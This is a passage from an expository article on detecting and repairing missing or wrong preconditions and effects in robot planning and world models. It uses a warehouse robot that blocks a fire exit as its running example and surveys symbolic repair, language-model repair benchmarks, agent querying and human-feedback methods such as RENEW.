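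Lin and colleagues tested their program on 15 benchmark domains after randomly adding and deleting preconditions and effects. Averaged over the domains, the program corrected 26% of the errors when it had only positive plans and 44% when it had both positive and negative plans. About two thirds of its changes were correct in both settings. Every repaired model gave the required result for every plan the program had received, even though more than half of the errors remained on average.

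They also made three faulty domains by hand. In two of them, positive plans alone led to no repairs, because the faulty models still allowed every plan that works in reality. With negative plans, the program corrected all the errors in all three. Harmful omissions are often of this kind. A model that omits the blocking effect still allows everything the robot can really do, as long as no task requires a blocked door, so only a rejected plan can reveal the error.

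Even in a simplified setting without parameters, finding the smallest repair is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the program repaired almost all the benchmark domains within 100 seconds.

### Harmful plans that don't fail

A negative plan has to contain a step that the agent can't carry out. A plan that ends with storing a pallet by the fire exit has no such step, because the robot can store it there. If the worker still marks the storing step as impossible, the program will look for an unmet precondition. It might decide that the robot can store pallets only by doors that are already blocked. That precondition would keep the robot away from clear doors, much as SAM's leftover preconditions do, but the model would still lack the effect.

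The worker can avoid this by adding a step that the harm would prevent, such as a person leaving through the fire exit, and marking that step as failed. The model then needs a leaving action with a clear door as a precondition.

A rejected plan may also come from a correct model whose goal doesn't mention the door. In that case, changing the actions would introduce an error into the model. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* that the term "model repair" presupposes that the actions are at fault.

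The search can only use facts that are already in the vocabulary, and it can't change which objects an action names. The program therefore can't add the blocking effect if there is no symbol for a blocked door, or if the action is store(pallet), which doesn't name the door. In the example above, the false rule about carrying a pallet would then be the only single change consistent with the worker's first two plans.

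### Repairs by language models

The symbolic program treats names as arbitrary labels, whereas a language model can use their meaning. It may predict that storing something by a door could block the door, even if nobody has rejected a plan. Older language models did little better than chance when Hu and colleagues tested them on detecting faulty action models, but newer ones are much better at proposing repairs.

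*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested 15 language models on 12 of Lin and colleagues' corrupted domains. The language models received only the faulty planning model in one version of the test, and also received the positive and negative plans in the other. The table compares the best results with those of the symbolic program. "Plans passed" is the share of positive and negative plans that had the required result after the repair.

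| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Plans passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without the plans | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2, with the plans | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the plans | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 92% |

GLM 5.2 corrected twice the share of errors that the symbolic program did, but 18% of the plans still gave the wrong result after its repairs. On Thoughtful, a domain based on a card game, only 6% of the plans passed, and DeepSeek's best setting did no better there. A single remaining error can affect many plans, so a mostly correct repair can still fail most tests.

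The best language model from 2025 reached an F1 of 0.53 without the plans, and the best from 2026 reached 0.85 at its default settings. Some of this may come from memorization, because the benchmark domains are public and may have been in the training data. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher also left out one domain that deliberately uses misleading names. A company's own warehouse model might also have unhelpful names, and it would have no published original in the training data.

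They suggest combining the two approaches, with a language model ranking the plausible changes and a symbolic program making sure every plan passes. In the warehouse, a language model would probably rank "storing a pallet blocks the door" above "driving out requires carrying a pallet", a choice the symbolic program can't make. Nobody built and tested this combination for the paper.

### Repair methods for missing effects

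Some repair methods look specifically for missing effects. One by Gragera and co-authors, which Bercher and colleagues describe in their survey, starts from a problem that the planner can't solve. It turns the repair into a new planning problem, in which the planner can add effects to actions while it searches for a plan. For example, if the warehouse model omits that moving a pallet away clears the door, the planner can't find a way to reopen a blocked exit. This method can add the missing effect.

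The method finds effects that are needed to solve tasks. It is much less useful for finding harmful effects, which worry safety reviewers more. For example, omitting blocked(door) doesn't make any ordinary task unsolvable, so the method leaves the model unchanged.

Another method in the survey (Chen et al., 2024) uses a language model to work out why a plan failed. Unlike the other repair methods discussed here, it can add new facts to the vocabulary, but it repairs only preconditions. For example, it could invent a fact for "the door is clear" and require it for driving out, but it couldn't add a pallet's effect on that fact.

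Bercher and colleagues also suggest requiring that two facts never hold together, such as a truck being in two places at once. No repair method they know of supports this type of requirement. In the warehouse, an engineer could state that a door is never clear while a pallet stands right beside it. A repair program could then use this one rule to add the blocking effect to every action that puts a pallet there, before any plan had failed. The engineer would still have to think of the rule.

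### Keeping several possible repairs

A robot can keep several possible repairs in play if they all fit the evidence. Hwang and Won (2026) tested this in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* on 24 simulated devices. Each device has two stages, and each stage accepts or rejects a combination of four settings according to a hidden rule, which works like an unknown precondition. A language model received six observations of each stage and proposed a rule. The controller could either follow that rule or give it half the weight and spread the other half over all the simple rules that fitted the observations.

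Keeping the alternative rules reduced total cost by 2.14%. In one task, which Hwang and Won chose as an illustration, a controller that relied on the proposed rules switched to a backup with a cost of 8 units, although 20 rules for one stage and nine for the other still fitted the evidence. A controller that kept the alternatives ran a test with a cost of 1 unit and found a route that worked, for a total cost of 4.25 units.

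Paying for tests was not always best. When the devices did many tasks in a row, the controller also learned from ordinary successes and failures. Weighting all the rules equally and buying no tests then cost less than favouring the language model's rule and choosing useful tests.

In these experiments, the controller observes whether each stage accepts the setting it tries. A robot with two possible repairs for the warehouse model could learn which is correct just as easily, by driving through a clear door without a load. But it would not learn whether pallets block the fire exit unless it looked at the exit again.

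### Questioning the agent

Reviewers can't read a model that is hidden inside a neural network or a company's software. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) reconstruct a readable model by asking the agent what would happen if it carried out a given plan. The agent answers with the number of steps it could complete and the resulting final state.

In one example, loading a package onto a truck should remove the package from its location, but a candidate model lacks this effect. A program queries the outcome of loading the same package twice. The candidate model predicts that both steps would work, but the agent can complete only the first, because the package is no longer there. When the agent can't finish a plan, the program uses the failure to work out the preconditions of the failed step and doesn't discard the candidate. The program can rule out the candidate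 by querying the outcome of loading the package once. The agent completes that plan, and the package is no longer at its old location, contrary to the candidate model's prediction.

The program builds the model one possible precondition or effect at a time. For each, it considers three versions: the fact is true, the fact is false, or the action doesn't mention it. It then uses a planner to find a question whose answer depends on which of two versions is correct. An answer that rules out a version also rules out every larger model containing it. This matters because even two actions and five facts allow $7^{10}$ models, or about 280 million.

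Logistics has 216 places where a precondition or effect could go, and the program needed only 68 questions. For Freecell, a card game with 2,000 such places, it needed 535 questions. Verma and colleagues proved that the program always finishes with a model that behaves exactly like the agent's if the user's vocabulary can express the agent's model and its actions have simple STRIPS-style preconditions and effects.

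What a reviewer learns depends on where the answers come from. If the robot answers from its own faulty model, it will report that the door stays clear, and the program will reproduce the omission. The reviewer can then read the robot's model but still has to notice the missing effect.

If the robot instead carries out the plan in a simulator, the answers to the user's questions can reveal effects that the robot's own model lacks. The user supplies the vocabulary and defines each fact in terms of the simulator's state, so the robot doesn't need a symbol for a blocked door. This is one of the few methods that can reveal an effect for which the agent has no variable, but it works only if the simulator represents the door and the pallet accurately and the user thinks to ask about doors.

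### Comparing imagined outcomes

Bhamidipaty and colleagues correct a neural world model without translating it into readable rules. Their method, dynamics learning from human feedback, is designed for a person to compare two short rollouts and choose the more physically realistic one. People have to judge realism rather than task performance, because otherwise they might prefer a rollout in which a robot takes a shortcut through a wall, and the training would reinforce the error.

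For a rollout $\sigma$, the method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the world model gives to each step:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

It treats the more probable rollout as the one that the model "prefers":

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

Training then adjusts the world model so that these preferences match the person's answers.

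Suppose the world model gives a 1% chance that storing a pallet blocks the door and a 99% chance that the door stays clear. A reviewer compares one rollout of each kind. The formula gives the blocked door a 1% probability of being preferred. If the reviewer picks the blocked door, the loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$, and training raises the probability of blocking. If the reviewer overlooks the difference and picks the clear door, the loss is only about 0.01, and training slightly lowers the probability of blocking, which makes the model's error worse.

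Each answer contains little information. To learn small environments from scratch, the method needed about a million labels to match or beat learning from 1,000 recorded transitions. At five seconds a label, that would take a person almost 1,400 hours. RENEW, the more efficient version, starts from a trained world model and collects labels mostly for states where the three networks in an ensemble disagree. The table shows the share of transitions in simulated mazes that the models predicted correctly after 1,600 labels, which would take just over two hours at the same speed.

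| Maze size | Before repair | Questions about random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Choosing the questions also preserved what the model had already learned. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, 100,000 labels for random states raised the model's prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026.

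A program with access to the true environment supplied every label in these experiments by picking the transition closest to the real one. No people took part. Fatigue therefore did not affect the labels, and the program detected subtle errors, such as a single wrong square, as reliably as obvious ones, such as a robot in the middle of a wall. Bhamidipaty and colleagues list tests with real, error-prone human labels among the most important next steps.

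RENEW aims to correct only coarse, obvious errors, such as a robot passing through a wall. There is good reason to expect people to notice these. Even infants expect solid objects to stay solid, and in WorldModelBench, a study with 67,000 human annotations, people reliably judged whether generated videos broke physical rules. A missing effect is harder to see because it often means that something stays as it was. If a heavy pallet crushes a power cable underneath it, the camera may show the same picture whether the cable is broken or intact.

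Showing two predicted outcomes side by side should help, because a person who wouldn't notice that a blocked door is missing from one picture may notice when the other picture shows it. This works only if one of the rollouts includes the effect. RENEW can draw several candidate outcomes from the world model and ask which is the most plausible. If the model gives blocking a 1% chance, four candidates include a blocked door only about 4% of the time. If all the networks confidently predict a clear door, RENEW is also unlikely to request feedback about that door.
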